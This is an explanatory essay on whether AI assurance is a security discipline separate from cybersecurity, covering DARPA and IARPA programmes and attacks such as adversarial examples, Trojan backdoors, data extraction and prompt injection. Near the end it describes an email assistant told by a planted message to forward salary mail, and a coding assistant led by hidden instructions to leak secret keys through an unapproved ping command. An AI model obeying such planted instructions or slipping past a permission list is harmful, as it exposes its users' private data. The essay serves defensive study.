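# Assurance of AI Systems as a Security Discipline Distinct from Cybersecurity, and the Government Programmes That Fund It

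## What it means to assure an AI system against attack

AI assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in how an artificial intelligence system will behave. For security, that evidence must cover behaviour under attack, such as what a system that reads road signs does when someone has put a sticker on a sign, or what an AI office assistant does when a document it summarises contains instructions planted by an attacker. Since 2019, two American research agencies have funded work on this problem: DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), which serves the Pentagon, and IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), its counterpart for the intelligence services. Some researchers hold that the work needs methods that cybersecurity lacks, while others consider it ordinary security engineering applied to a new kind of software. A third group holds that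 confidence must come from proof built into the design.

### Assurance, security and safety

The phrase "justified confidence" comes from international standards for software. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), applies it to AI. Under its definition, assurance comes from gathering and evaluating information about a system. It is justified confidence that the system does what its makers claim and deserves trust "in context", meaning in the setting where it is used. A developer can be confident without testing anything, but that confidence becomes justified when other people can inspect the grounds for it. Because the setting matters, tests of a sign reader on dry, sunny roads justify little confidence in the same reader in snow.

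Assurance is evidence that a system is secure. A model might withstand every attack anyone ever tries and still lack assurance if nobody has shown that it would.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may corrupt, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes on arrival. This catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes by Eve, who can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can handle ordinary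 traffic well and still be vulnerable to remote hacking.

Not everyone distinguishes AI safety from AI security. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use among safety risks, as Lin and colleagues point out. In early 2025, the US and UK governments instead began to frame AI safety mainly as a security issue, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). The nuclear sector has distinguished the two more firmly. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes treaties and negotiations that dealt with accidents and malicious actors separately. The distinction is worth keeping for AI because safety and security require different evidence. Engineers can estimate from experience roughly how often an accident will happen, but an attacker picks the case in which the system fails, however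 rare that case is.

Securing AI is also a different job from using AI for cyber defence. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an AI agent that analyses network logs, detects anomalies and starts countermeasures. Such an agent protects other machines but may still be vulnerable to being fooled itself. The two jobs overlap when attackers target the defensive tool. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which researchers found a "universal" attack, a single trick that works across many inputs, against the security company Cylance's AI malware detector.

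### How cybersecurity finds and fixes a flaw

There is a settled routine for handling weaknesses in ordinary software, and a flaw in LangChain illustrates it. Developers use the LangChain framework to connect language models to databases and other programs. One of its components, LLMMathChain, is meant to do mathematics, and that purpose serves as its specification, the statement of what the code should do. Smith and Ingram report that the component relied on exec, a Python command that runs whatever code it receives. An attacker could therefore make the component run a program of their choosing.

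This is clearly a flaw, because a calculator should not run arbitrary programs. It is in specific lines of code that other programmers can read, and it has a public identifier, CVE-2023-29374, which every LangChain user can look up to check their own version. Developers then need to write a patch, a corrected version of those lines, and retest the component by sending the malicious text again, confirming that nothing runs, and checking that it still does sums.

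Many flaws in AI systems are of this kind, because a model is always surrounded by ordinary software. Flaws in the model itself fit the routine less well because of how models are made.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer before it produced, multiplies them by weights, adds further numbers called biases, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

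$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are its weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. For an image, $a_0$ is the list of pixel values, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label. People choose the number of layers and the function. They do not choose the weights, of which an image classifier has millions.

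Training sets the weights. The developer collects examples with known right answers, say photographs of road signs with their names, and starts from arbitrary weights. The network labels some photographs, a loss function measures how far its answers fall from the right ones, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out for every weight which way to nudge it so that the loss goes down. Then the computer does the same with more photographs, many thousands of times over. In symbols, training looks for the parameters

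$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights and biases $\Theta$, $x_i$ is an example, $z_i$ its right label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so developers settle for weights that do well enough.

The trained network contains no line of code about octagons or the colour red. If it recognises stop signs, it does so through the combined effect of weights across all its layers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave reason to doubt that one could find a part that stands for "octagon" and check it. They found that the images that most strongly activated a single unit had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, but that images that activated a random combination of units had just as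 much in common. As far as they could tell, the meaning lay in the whole layer rather than in its individual units.

The model has no written specification beyond the labelled examples. Developers usually check it by holding back some of those examples, called the validation set, and counting how many the finished model gets right. This is a sound measure of average performance on inputs like those the developer collected, but it does not establish how the model behaves on other inputs, which an attacker is free to try.

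### What the attacker can touch

In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the platforms that AI runs on to traditional cybersecurity. They sort these machine learning attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which might be the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to a finished model, or only the ability to send it queries.

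An evasion attack requires access only to a finished model's inputs, which the attacker changes so that the model gets them wrong. In an early physical case, researchers printed a pair of eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a facial recognition system or impersonate someone else. Such an attack is easiest for someone who knows the model's weights and can compute which changes are most effective. Keeping the weights secret is a weak defence, though, because an attacker without them can query the model and adjust the input based on its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting input against the real target.

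Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues recount that around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. They could attempt this because the filter kept learning from incoming mail. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance tends to be noticeable, since the ordinary accuracy figures fall.

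A Trojan barely changes those figures. It is a hidden behaviour, often called a backdoor in the literature, that a model shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, known as a trigger. When IARPA set up its programme *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, it gave the example of an attacker who adds a few pictures to the training data of a sign reader. The pictures show stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". A self-driving car with this reader behaves normally until somebody puts a sticky note on a stop sign, and then it drives through without stopping.

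Gu and colleagues had already built such a model, with a yellow Post-it note among the triggers, and its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on the customer's own validation set. The tampered model reaches the target because no image in that set contains the trigger. Some of the effect survived when they retrained a tampered classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and its accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

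A trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users will notice that something is wrong, but it need not be artificial. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A Trojan could make it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Protecting the training data would help keep Trojans out, but IARPA considers the vast public data sets now in use impractical to secure or monitor. Many developers also start from a model published online by someone else, and a Trojan in that model may carry over to theirs.

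Other attackers try to extract a model's training data or the model itself. In 2015 researchers reconstructed recognisable faces of individuals from a facial recognition model, in a demonstration that Smith and Ingram reproduce. In 2016 another group copied models from several online services by sending queries and studying the answers. Attackers generally cannot extract an exact copy, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a model that performs about as well on the same task can be enough. The attacker can then inspect the copy's weights to prepare an evasion attack on the original.

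Prompt injection is specific to language models. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it should work on as the same kind of text, so anyone who can write into the material can insert instructions that the model may follow. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, uses stored documents to answer questions. Smith and Ingram cite a vulnerability through which those documents could cause it to leak data. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or training.

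### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

Evasion can work even when the changes to the input are too small for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains much of why with a short calculation, which shows that even a linear classifier, about the simplest model there is, has this weakness.

A linear classifier might have 10,000 input features, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 image. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, then labels the image "stop sign" if the total is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One picture of a stop sign scores +1.0, so the classifier labels it correctly.

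An attacker may now change each feature by 0.02, which is 2% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. A single change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, far too little to matter. But all 10,000 changes push in the same direction:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.0$$

The score falls from +1.0 to −1.0, so the answer is now "speed limit". A general formula in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the same figure. To turn a score into its opposite, the attacker must change each feature by twice the size of the score divided by the sum of the sizes of all the weights, here 2 × 1.0 / 100 = 0.02.

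Now suppose that a tester changes each feature by the same 0.02 but tosses a coin for the direction. Most of the changes cancel out. The sum of many independent moves of equal size typically grows with the square root of their number, so the score moves by about

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$$

and ends up near 0.98 or 1.02. Flipping the answer would take a movement 50 times the typical one. A standard bound for sums of this kind (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the chance of that below one in 10<sup>500</sup>. The tester could run random trials for a lifetime and record a perfect result each time, on a picture for which an attacker finds the fatal change at once.

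The gap widens as the number of features grows. The worst change moves the score 10 times as far as a typical random change when the input has 100 features, 100 times as far when it has 10,000, and 1,000 times as far when it has a million.

Real models behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s with changes of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits, but the error rate of a linear model trained to tell them apart rose from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues found that chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 made a network with two hidden layers misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors in 5% of cases.

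It is doubtful that the linear calculation also explains what goes wrong in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers make networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found evidence against it. An image and its altered version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Theoretical work on the cause continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The contrast between chosen and random changes has been measured and holds whatever the cause turns out to be.

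Adding noise to the training data does little to protect a network against adversarial images either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two ways of randomly changing every pixel in the training images. The resulting networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

A long run of passes on random tests is good evidence that a model rarely fails by chance, but almost no evidence that it will withstand someone who is looking for a failure. To justify confidence under attack, a tester has to search for the worst input about as hard as an attacker would, and then persuade others that the search was hard enough.

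### From adversarial examples to government programmes

Evasion is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a 1988 theoretical paper and to 2004 attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters. The first known poisoning attack followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. All of this mainly interested people who worked on security.

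In 2013 two groups independently found that they could use optimisation to search directly for the most damaging change. One group, Szegedy and colleagues, named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and made altered copies that looked the same to the eye. AlexNet labelled every copy "ostrich". Many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the fault could not be an accident of one training run. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to a single step, which works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, then shifts every pixel that way by the same small amount. This took so little computation that anyone could try the attack. In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced another kind of attack,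 the Trojan.

Researchers proposed defences throughout these years, and others kept breaking them. On 24 January 2019 DARPA published a notice for a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). The notice described an arms race that the defenders were not winning and, as MeriTalk reported at the time, said the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic". Existing defences countered specific attacks. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, along with a theory of what makes a model defensible. That February, IARPA invited proposals for two programmes. SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) dealt with the extraction of training data, and TrojAI dealt with detecting Trojans in finished models. IARPA had planned TrojAI as a two-year effort, but it was still running five years later.

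## The case that AI needs its own security discipline

DARPA and IARPA started their programmes in the belief that AI has weaknesses that ordinary security work does not address. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, explained this view at an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, transcribed in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He said that AI systems consist of software, so "they inherit all the cyber vulnerabilities", but that they also have "unique classes of vulnerabilities", and he gave evasion attacks as examples.

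MeriTalk reports that Turek considers the usual protections, such as limiting who can reach a model and through which interface, important but not fully sufficient. One reason is that access controls do not stop extraction by queries, since the attacker may be a customer authorised to send them.

Turek asked for new security strategies, but the full argument calls for a new discipline. Security engineers specify what a product should do, look for deviations, fix faults and check third-party components. If none of these steps works on a trained model, then skill in them is poor preparation for securing models, and the work needs its own methods, people and money. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes this position in order to reject it. According to the paper, proponents consider AI and software "different in kind" and want separate centres for handling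 reports of AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. They also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI testing while the technology is changing fast.

### No specification to check against

Engineers can, in principle, write down the complete correct behaviour of a traditional program. They can also state what must be true before and after each operation, so the first condition that fails shows where the program went wrong. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) contrasts this with a self-driving car, for which a complete specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. Engineers train a network for such a task largely because no one can write that logic down.

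The lack of a precise specification is more serious for security, because confidence under attack depends on the worst case, and guaranteeing the worst case requires a policy that states what must never happen. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes finding the right language for such policies as an open problem. At the time, researchers could define a model's integrity only informally. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says more generally that people often cannot specify in advance the properties they want an AI system to have, and so have trouble verifying them.

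Like neural networks, most ordinary software has no complete specification. The CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites as proven correct, are exceptions. But a neural network, unlike ordinary software, also has no meaningful intermediate steps to which an engineer could attach conditions. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* proposes the fairly modest remedy of checking partial properties that link inputs to outputs, such as that a translation should not change much when a synonym replaces a word. A security engineer could learn to check such properties without changing profession.

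### No line of code to correct

When programmers found the flaw in LangChain's calculator, they could rewrite the lines that caused it. A neural network has no such lines, and each of its weights affects its output for many inputs. Even in the linear classifier of the previous section, changing one weight alters the score of every image in which the corresponding pixel is not zero. A developer can retrain the model to classify one image correctly, but must then find out what else has changed.

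Sinha and colleagues note that a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, but researchers have made little progress against adversarial examples in over a decade of study. The survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) describes the weaknesses of learning algorithms as inherent limitations that nobody can yet fully fix.

Sinha and colleagues point out that cybersecurity also has flaws of this sort. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. Flaws that can't be patched are still the exception in ordinary software, but they are common in trained models.

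The opacity of AI models has less precedent in older technology. The developers of a closed-source program can read it even if its customers can't, but nobody can read a large network in that way, including the people who trained it. Turek told the CSIS audience that modern machine learning systems are often opaque, and his host, Gregory Allen, added that a language model will readily generate an explanation of its answer, but that the explanation often bears no resemblance to the actual cause. Of the premises, opacity best supports separate methods, because so much of security practice depends on somebody being able to find the fault.

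### Data and models from strangers

Leading models train on what Turek called essentially all the data on the internet. MeriTalk quotes him as saying this will make it difficult to give "some strong assurance statement about what is in your dataset". Developers who start from someone else's model have a similar difficulty.

Ordinary software also contains parts from strangers, since a company that installs a closed-source program relies on its supplier and on whoever wrote the supplier's libraries. But tampering is easier to find and prove in ordinary software than in an AI system. An expert who takes a suspicious library apart may find the malicious instruction and show it to others. In a data set, the equivalent might be a few wrongly labelled photographs among millions. In a finished model, the expert can inspect only the weights, and even suspicious behaviour does not prove tampering,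 because ordinary training can produce weaknesses that act like Trojans.

So this is an old problem that machine learning makes considerably worse, and IARPA's own researchers on Trojans seem to agree. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that cybersecurity professionals need new strategies and frameworks, but that traditional measures must be "leveraged, and extended" to cover poisoned data, hidden triggers and compromised suppliers. It therefore calls for enlarging cybersecurity, though one might expect this programme's researchers to argue hardest for a separate discipline.

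### Attacks that look like mistakes

When a model gives a strange answer, the defender has to determine whether the input is new to the model or part of an attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) identifies this as one reason defenders find it hard to be confident in a model. The software runs correctly whether a stop sign carries an attacker's sticker or a patch of snow.

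Turek raises a similar difficulty about customers who mine a model for its contents, since their queries are very hard to tell from normal use. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million customers, 100 of whom are mining the model, and a detector catches 99% of the miners but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 miners and 9,999 honest customers. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, so the service could hardly cut off everyone flagged.

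Security teams that watch computer networks for intruders have faced the same arithmetic since long before anyone attacked a neural network. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes the wider challenges as "in many ways not unique to ML", because security researchers already deal with intermittent bugs and huge codebases that are hard to interpret. Investigators who suspect a conventional break-in, however, can often confirm it afterwards by finding an action that broke a rule, such as a program opening a file it had no permission to open. Machine learning removes that check, because a model can misread a sign without breaking any rule inside the machine.

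### Too many inputs to try

People have never tested software by trying every possible input, since even a simple program can have too many. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Testers also cannot try every grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, because with 256 possible shades per pixel there are 256<sup>10,000</sup> of them, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

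Software testers cannot try every input, so they read the code, see which inputs it treats alike, and try some from each group. They also use fuzz testing, feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. This works without a specification, because a crash is a fault whatever the program is for. A classifier that gives the wrong label does not crash, and inspecting its weights does not readily show which inputs it treats alike. The size of the input space therefore matters mainly because nobody has a specification or readable code for the classifier, and it adds less to the case for a separate discipline than it first appears to.

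FedScoop's *DARPA's Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models* reports that Turek said current benchmarks often fail to predict how AI systems perform in the real world. This weakens the value of test scores and is a reason for better evaluation, which he also asked for.

### The argument applied to AI agents

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as email or a code editor. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked in the Federal Register (2026) for information on how to secure agents. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which has over 270 North American research organisations as members, replied on 11 March with help from its subcommittee, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for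 Artificial Intelligence Agents* that current security models "are inadequate for autonomous agents".

They give several reasons for this. When an agent acts for a person, it is unclear how much of that person's authority it should receive. The risk depends on who uses the agent, for what and in what setting, and nobody can predict this for a system that chooses its own steps. An agent may act before a human has time to stop it, and one compromised agent can mislead downstream agents within hours. If AI also wrote the agent's code, it may be hard to tell who is accountable for a failure.

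Greenstadt and colleagues also doubt that familiar tests will carry over to AI agents. An agent can respond in so many ways that fuzz testing becomes harder, and some flaws appear only under conditions that are hard to foresee. They would also re-examine the concept of input sanitisation, which removes or neutralises dangerous parts of an input before a program uses it. Sanitisation works well when engineers can list the characters that a database would treat as a command, but less well for a language model, which has no firm line between data and instructions.

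But much of the response is about questions that security engineers have handled for decades, such as how much authority to delegate, which is an access control problem. The response's claim that there is no way to audit an agent's actions is too strong if taken literally, because an operator can log every command the agent issues. A log does not show why the agent issued a command, which is the opacity problem again. The response also contains no measurements of how much worse existing methods perform on agents than on other software.

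The response is cautious about how different agents are. It recommends studying earlier leaps in computing, such as the move from assembly code to higher-level languages, when ambiguities in translation between the layers created new vulnerabilities. It also says that it is unclear how far those lessons apply. Its call for closer ties between researchers and working cybersecurity professionals suggests that it does not seek to leave cybersecurity behind. A blog post about the response, *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), uses stronger wording, describing securing agents as in many ways "fundamentally different" from the cybersecurity challenges of the past.

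Other responses to CAISI took a similar middle position. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement both that agents bring novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute, likewise argues in *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that existing frameworks do not fully cover agents. It adds that the government can draw on the hard lessons it learned about access control and suppliers when it adopted networked computing.

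### From new tools to a new discipline

The premises make a good case for new methods, above all because nobody can debug weights as they would debug code. It is less clear whether the work also needs a separate profession. In the research literature that Sinha and colleagues discuss, no paper on cyber red teams, the groups authorised to attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses, reported an attack on an AI component. So the existing profession lacked the skill, at least in its published work, but its members can learn it. Security researchers were among the first to attack machine learning. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), one speaker described how his team had fooled a model that detected computer worms.

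The case for dedicated funding does not depend on AI assurance being a separate discipline. Turek told CSIS that DARPA sometimes funds a programme to create a research community, where it sees a gap and where defence needs differ from those of industry or universities. That reasoning would justify a budget for AI assurance even if every researcher it funded worked in a cybersecurity department. Cryptography, too, has its own mathematics, specialists and conferences, yet most people still regard it as part of security.

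There is also disagreement about what the discipline would cover. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) says AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", because it now takes in strategy, policy and institutions as well as engineering. Its definition includes protecting model weights from theft and using AI to strengthen cyber defence. But it also recommends building on existing practice and developing new capabilities only where AI-specific risks demand them. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for the paper, and none of the ten ranked most important is specifically about evasion, poisoning or Trojans. The ten include sharing information about incidents, limiting what agents may do, and protecting weights with tamper-proof hardware.

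That ranking came from a workshop of only 14 people. Several authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing. They disclose that some of the recommendations could expand its market, and RAND, the research institute that employs some of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. A separate field would bring business to firms that already do this work, though that does not make the recommendations wrong.

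*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws the boundary differently, placing security threat modelling inside a wider safety assessment. It argues that threat modelling, which lists likely attackers and the routes they might take, is unsuitable for measuring the harms that AI systems can cause. It also warns against borrowing established terms without the rigour behind them. A cyber red team tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. If a company uses "red team" for a much looser exercise on a chatbot, its customers may feel more assured than they should.

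### The National Academies and the "emerging discipline"

The US National Science Foundation gave the National Academy of Sciences a $250,000 EAGER award for a workshop and an issue paper. The award runs from September 2025 to the end of August 2026, and its purpose, according to the abstract, was to "characterize the emerging discipline of AI security". The statement of task for the paper, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, uses nearly the same phrase. The wording assumes that a discipline is emerging, which is disputed, but a small exploratory grant is weak evidence that the foundation has taken a position on that question.

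The meeting took place in Washington and online on 20 and 21 April 2026, under the National Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience. Its agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), left open whether AI needs its own security discipline. One session was to define AI security and distinguish it from traditional cybersecurity and from AI safety. The panellists were Jonathan Petit, who leads AI security research at the chip company Qualcomm; Siwei Lyu, a specialist in detecting manipulated media; and Giovanni Vigna, a security researcher who co-founded an anti-malware company. Howard Shrobe of DARPA moderated the audience discussion.

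Another session that day was about how far established security principles carry over to AI, including least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access it needs) and defence in depth (stacking several protections in case one fails). Other sessions covered threat modelling, agents and ways of measuring security. The speakers on threat modelling included Barton Miller, who founded fuzz testing in 1988, and those on agents included Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy of attacks. Many of the people the Academies invited to define AI security had made their careers in cybersecurity.

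*Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026), the Academies' short account of the meeting, lists the topics and quotes Ellen Zegura of the National Science Foundation, who called the challenge "incredibly urgent". It gives no agreed definition, but says the discussions will inform the issue paper. The Academies' website still listed that paper as in progress on 20 August 2026, eleven days before the grant was due to end, and the paper does not appear to have come out by early October.

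The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), released in June, deals mainly with how AI changes attack and defence in cyberspace. It also supports one premise of the case for a separate discipline, that generative AI systems offer no clear guarantees about their behaviour. It compares the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than anyone learned to secure them, and cybersecurity grew into a profession after a series of major incidents. That history is a precedent for a new security profession, though cybersecurity went on to absorb many later technologies.

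## The case that AI security is ordinary security engineering

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's main civilian cyber defence agency, takes the opposite view. It set out its position in an August 2023 post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. In it, Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Spring, a senior technical adviser, wrote that "AI is a type of software system". Secure by Design is CISA's demand that all software manufacturers treat their customers' security as a core business requirement from the first plan to the end of a product's life, and ship products that are secure with little or no configuration. Two months later, CISA (2023) and its partners abroad extended their joint Secure by Design guidance to makers of AI systems and models.

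Lai and Spring accept that AI has problems of its own, and that adversarial inputs differ in practice from the nearest familiar problems, such as a program that fails to check its input, even if the concept is similar. Their argument is mainly about what to do first. Someone who wants a security camera's software to miss an intruder can design a pattern that fools the model, or can break into the computer it runs on and change the output. Protecting the model against such patterns achieves little while attackers can still break into the computer.

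In November 2024, CISA applied the same reasoning to testing. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa argued that AI red teaming is part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that software engineers have practised for over four decades. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. They accept that AI needs new tools and benchmarks, but see no difference large enough to justify a drastically different approach.

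The position became more explicit on 1 May 2026, when CISA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies, from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as "a separate or standalone discipline". The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software and communicate over networks, and so face many of the same threats as other IT.

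### The model is one component

A deployed model depends on servers, libraries, stored data and the credentials that connect them. Attackers can exploit all of these without knowing anything about neural networks. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a popular library for building models. The attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public index under the name of a real PyTorch component. The standard installation tool gave priority to the public index, so it downloaded the malicious version, which copied files from developers' home directories.

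Model files can be dangerous in the same way. Many developers share models as Pickle files, which can run commands when someone opens them. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that exploited this, and others were still turning up a year later. The remedies are ordinary: safer file formats, digital signatures, and opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. In 2023, Lai and Spring had asked for protection against such attacks. They also wanted AI flaws to have public identifiers, and manufacturers to list models and training data among a product's components, as they would software libraries.

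Smith and Ingram think such attacks are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker can get into the system.

### Ordinary software is also unpredictable

The case for a separate discipline depends on a contrast with ordinary software, which Spring and Bawa think is harder to specify, read and repair than the contrast implies. In 1986, a race condition in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, in which operations happened in the wrong order, led to several deaths. Such faults may appear only occasionally, and it can be hard to tell which lines of code to change. Small changes to the input can also have large effects in ordinary software, as they can in neural networks. In 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take total control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes.

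These examples show that flaws in ordinary software can be as hard to find as flaws in a model. They are weaker evidence that software flaws are as hard to fix, because programmers could correct the NGINX code once they found the fault.

Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem to support their claim that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". Under the theorem, no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. That is a different claim, and engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, as they have for the seL4 microkernel.

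A better comparison is with people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares a manipulated language model to a computer user who falls for a phishing email or installs malicious code. No patch stops people from being deceived, and no company has a complete specification of its employees. Companies therefore limit what one deceived employee can do, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments. An operating system should likewise remain secure whatever its user does.

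The comparison with employees isn't perfect, because an attacker can try thousands of versions of a trick on a copy of a model without anyone noticing, then use the best one against every customer who runs that model. Employees differ from one another, and some report suspicious emails.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, develops the idea into a design rule. Engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it through a reference monitor, which is software that checks every requested action against a written policy before the action happens. The rule does not depend on whether the model is sound, misaligned or carrying a Trojan.

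### An assistant that reads and sends email

An attacker could target an assistant that reads a sales manager's inbox, drafts replies and can send them. The attacker could email her a price enquiry with an extra line telling the assistant to find the latest message about salaries and forward it to an outside address. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a public contest with a similar set-up, in which participants could attack a simulated assistant only by sending it email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, argues that operators should assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Her company can still use standard protections to limit the harm if it does.

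| Standard protection | In the email assistant | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and short-lived credentials | The assistant has its own login, which opens one mailbox and soon expires | Access to colleagues' mail, and long use of a stolen key |
| Isolation | It has no command line and no internet connection except through the mail gateway | Leaks through web requests or other programs |
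| Provenance checks | The company verifies signatures on the model and libraries before installing them | Use of a file that someone has swapped or altered |
| Least privilege | While drafting a reply, the assistant can open only that conversation | Retrieval of the salary message |
| Check on every action | The gateway compares each recipient with a list and holds messages to anyone else | Mail to the attacker's address |
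| Human approval | The manager confirms attachments and new recipients | Some harmful messages that pass the other checks |
| Logging | A separate machine records what the assistant reads and sends | Nothing directly, but investigators can trace an attack |

All these protections are older than language models, and none requires anyone to understand the model's weights. However, they must cover every route out of the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, a programming assistant that required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make it read secret keys and leak them through ping. This was a mistake in a list of permitted commands, a kind of mistake security engineers know how to correct.

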